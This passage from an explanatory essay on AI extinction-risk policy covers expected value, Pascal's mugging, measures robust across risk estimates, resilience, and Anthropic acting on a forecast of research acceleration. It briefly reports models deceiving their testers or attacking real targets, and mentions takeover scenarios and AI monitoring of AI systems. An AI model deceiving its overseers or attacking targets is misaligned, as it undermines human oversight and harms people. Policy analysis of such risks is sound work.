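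The measure might also backfire. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could concentrate power in a few large laboratories or hamper the use of AI for defence. A pause that bound only the careful companies could let careless ones take the lead. If a measure has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain falls from 8.3 million lives to about 5 million. If the chance of backfiring is 50%, the expected gain is zero, and at 60% there is an expected loss of about 1.7 million lives.

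When people are unsure whether a policy would work or backfire, higher stakes don't strengthen the case for it, because they increase the possible harm along with the possible benefit. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious danger therefore has more reason than a sceptic to check that a proposed measure wouldn't make it worse.

### Pascal's mugging

The calculation so far counts only people alive now, but some people also count everyone who might be born later. If humanity could otherwise have ten thousand trillion descendants, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation, more than the 0.1-point reduction would. By this reasoning, almost any effect on the risk of extinction, however tiny or doubtful, outweighs everything else a government could do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people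 should believe in God because even a minute chance of an infinite reward is worth any earthly sacrifice.

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a short dialogue showing that the problem doesn't require infinite rewards. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger claims to have magical powers and keeps raising his offer. If Pascal puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, which is worth a thousand days in expectation. The mugger can offset any tiny probability Pascal names by promising a large enough reward. This version of the problem became known as *Pascal's mugging*.

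Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say why. He could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, though any threshold would be arbitrary. He could limit how much he values any reward. Or he could become more doubtful as the promises grow, since a stranger who promises a quadrillion days of life is less believable than one who promises a hundred.

A 10% or even a 1% credence in extinction from AI differs from the mugger's case because people often act on probabilities this small. They insure their houses against fire when the chance of one is well below 1% a year, and astronomers took a 3% chance of an asteroid impact very seriously. The argument for acting on AI risk also doesn't depend on enormous stakes, as the mugger's offer does. If AI threatened eight million people rather than eight billion, a 1% chance would still mean 80,000 expected deaths,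 and most people would want their government to do something about it. But if the mugger could promise no more than all the wealth in the world, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of getting it would be worth less than a dollar.

Critics answer that this argument assumes the 1% figure without support. They have a point, because being able to imagine a danger doesn't justify giving it a 1% chance. If officials gave a 1% chance to each of 200 imagined disasters, they would have to expect about two of them to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence before worrying.

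The case for AI risk has more support than that. Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, and existing models have sometimes deceived their testers or attacked real targets. How much this raises the chance of extinction is a matter of judgment, and someone could reasonably put the chance much lower than 1%. But a government still has to decide whether to fund the $100 billion measure, even if it declines to estimate the risk. With the figures above, the measure is worth buying if the risk of extinction is higher than about 0.012%. A government that understood this and turned the measure down would be acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure wouldn't work. Either belief might be correct, but it needs defending as much as the 1% estimate does.

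### Measures that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers sensibly added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

The RAND review, published in April 2026, describes such policies in more detail. It is about when AGI will arrive rather than whether it will kill anyone. Language models drafted most of the text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, then work out what they would need.

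This is good advice, but planners who follow it still have to judge probabilities. They prepare for a war over Taiwan and not for an alien invasion because they think the invasion far less likely. Someone who considers an AI takeover as far-fetched as an alien invasion would not prepare for it either. Planners also have limited budgets, so they have to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Rough judgments of probability may be enough for this, which helps when nobody can defend a precise number.

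Sarma and colleagues separate investments that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives at certain times. Governments should always want staff who understand AI, the ability to test advanced systems, ways to track progress and places to negotiate with other countries. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is coming soon. A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would be much worse than starting too soon. The review gives this argument some credit but warns that it can justify almost any amount of spending, and that research prevented by a premature rule is a real loss, even though nobody can measure it.

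The right moment to act also varies with the danger. If a model can help someone design a deadly pathogen, officials need to know as soon as the model exists, not when it goes on sale. They can adjust job policies after seeing how AI affects employment, but they have to set up retraining and benefits beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which signs would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

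They don't want such signs to trigger automatic responses, because the significance of a threshold is often unclear until a system crosses it. That caution is understandable, but if officials decide only which signs to watch for and not how to respond, they may have the same argument again when the signs appear. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and the review acknowledges that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

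Policies that help at every level of risk can still fall far short if the risk is high. A government might hire excellent testers and still have no means of stopping a dangerous system. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within the next few years, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. People who put the risk at 10% can therefore support all these policies and still think much stronger ones are needed.

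### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a broader position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology. The idea comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which "normal" includes inventions as important as electricity and the internet. They also announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will study what limits AI's effects and how institutions should adapt.

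Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients, which takes years. Many enthusiasts overlook this obstacle, and many sceptics point it out without considering how to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues favor a mixture of defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. A hospital that can keep working after its computers fail, for example, is better protected against a cyberattack whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a rogue AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on every developer aligning its models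 or on keeping the models from people who would misuse them.

Resilience appeals to people who disagree about extinction because most of its benefits don't depend on who is right. Better defences against hacking and disease would be useful even if AI never tried to harm anyone. They would also make an AI takeover harder, since most takeover scenarios involve hacking or biological weapons. But recovery requires survivors who still control their future, so resilience is much better suited to a global catastrophe than to an existential one. The case for resilience also relies on a forecast that human institutions will slow the effects of AI enough for people to adapt. Someone who expects a superintelligence to get around those institutions would have less confidence in resilience.

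Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their disagreement with people who want to slow AI down is therefore partly about how much time society needs and how to use it.

### Anthropic's decision to act on a forecast

In the same month, Anthropic applied a safety threshold to itself because of what it expected to happen. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) calls a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet the threshold if it observes that AI's help with research has doubled the pace of progress, or expects that it will.

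On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

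Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for observations. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. On 2 November, Anthropic had admitted to investors that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If a company takes six months to notice that its pace has doubled, it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, with safeguards planned for six months' worth.

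METR used the unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Because the result was so close and so uncertain, waiting for a measurement of exactly 2 before acting would make little sense.

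Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's forecast is sound. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. A company has little reason to invent a danger that brings extra obligations, but investors may welcome news that its research is accelerating.

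By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a government could not restrict anyone based on this forecast, because it couldn't show citizens the reasons. They allow private companies to use such forecasts, and Anthropic was imposing duties only on itself. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by both staff and AI systems, and systematically assessing its models' alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

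On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause like this is easy to reverse if the forecast proves wrong. But it may do little about the danger the threshold was written for, which comes from AI doing research inside the company, where a model can be used without being released.
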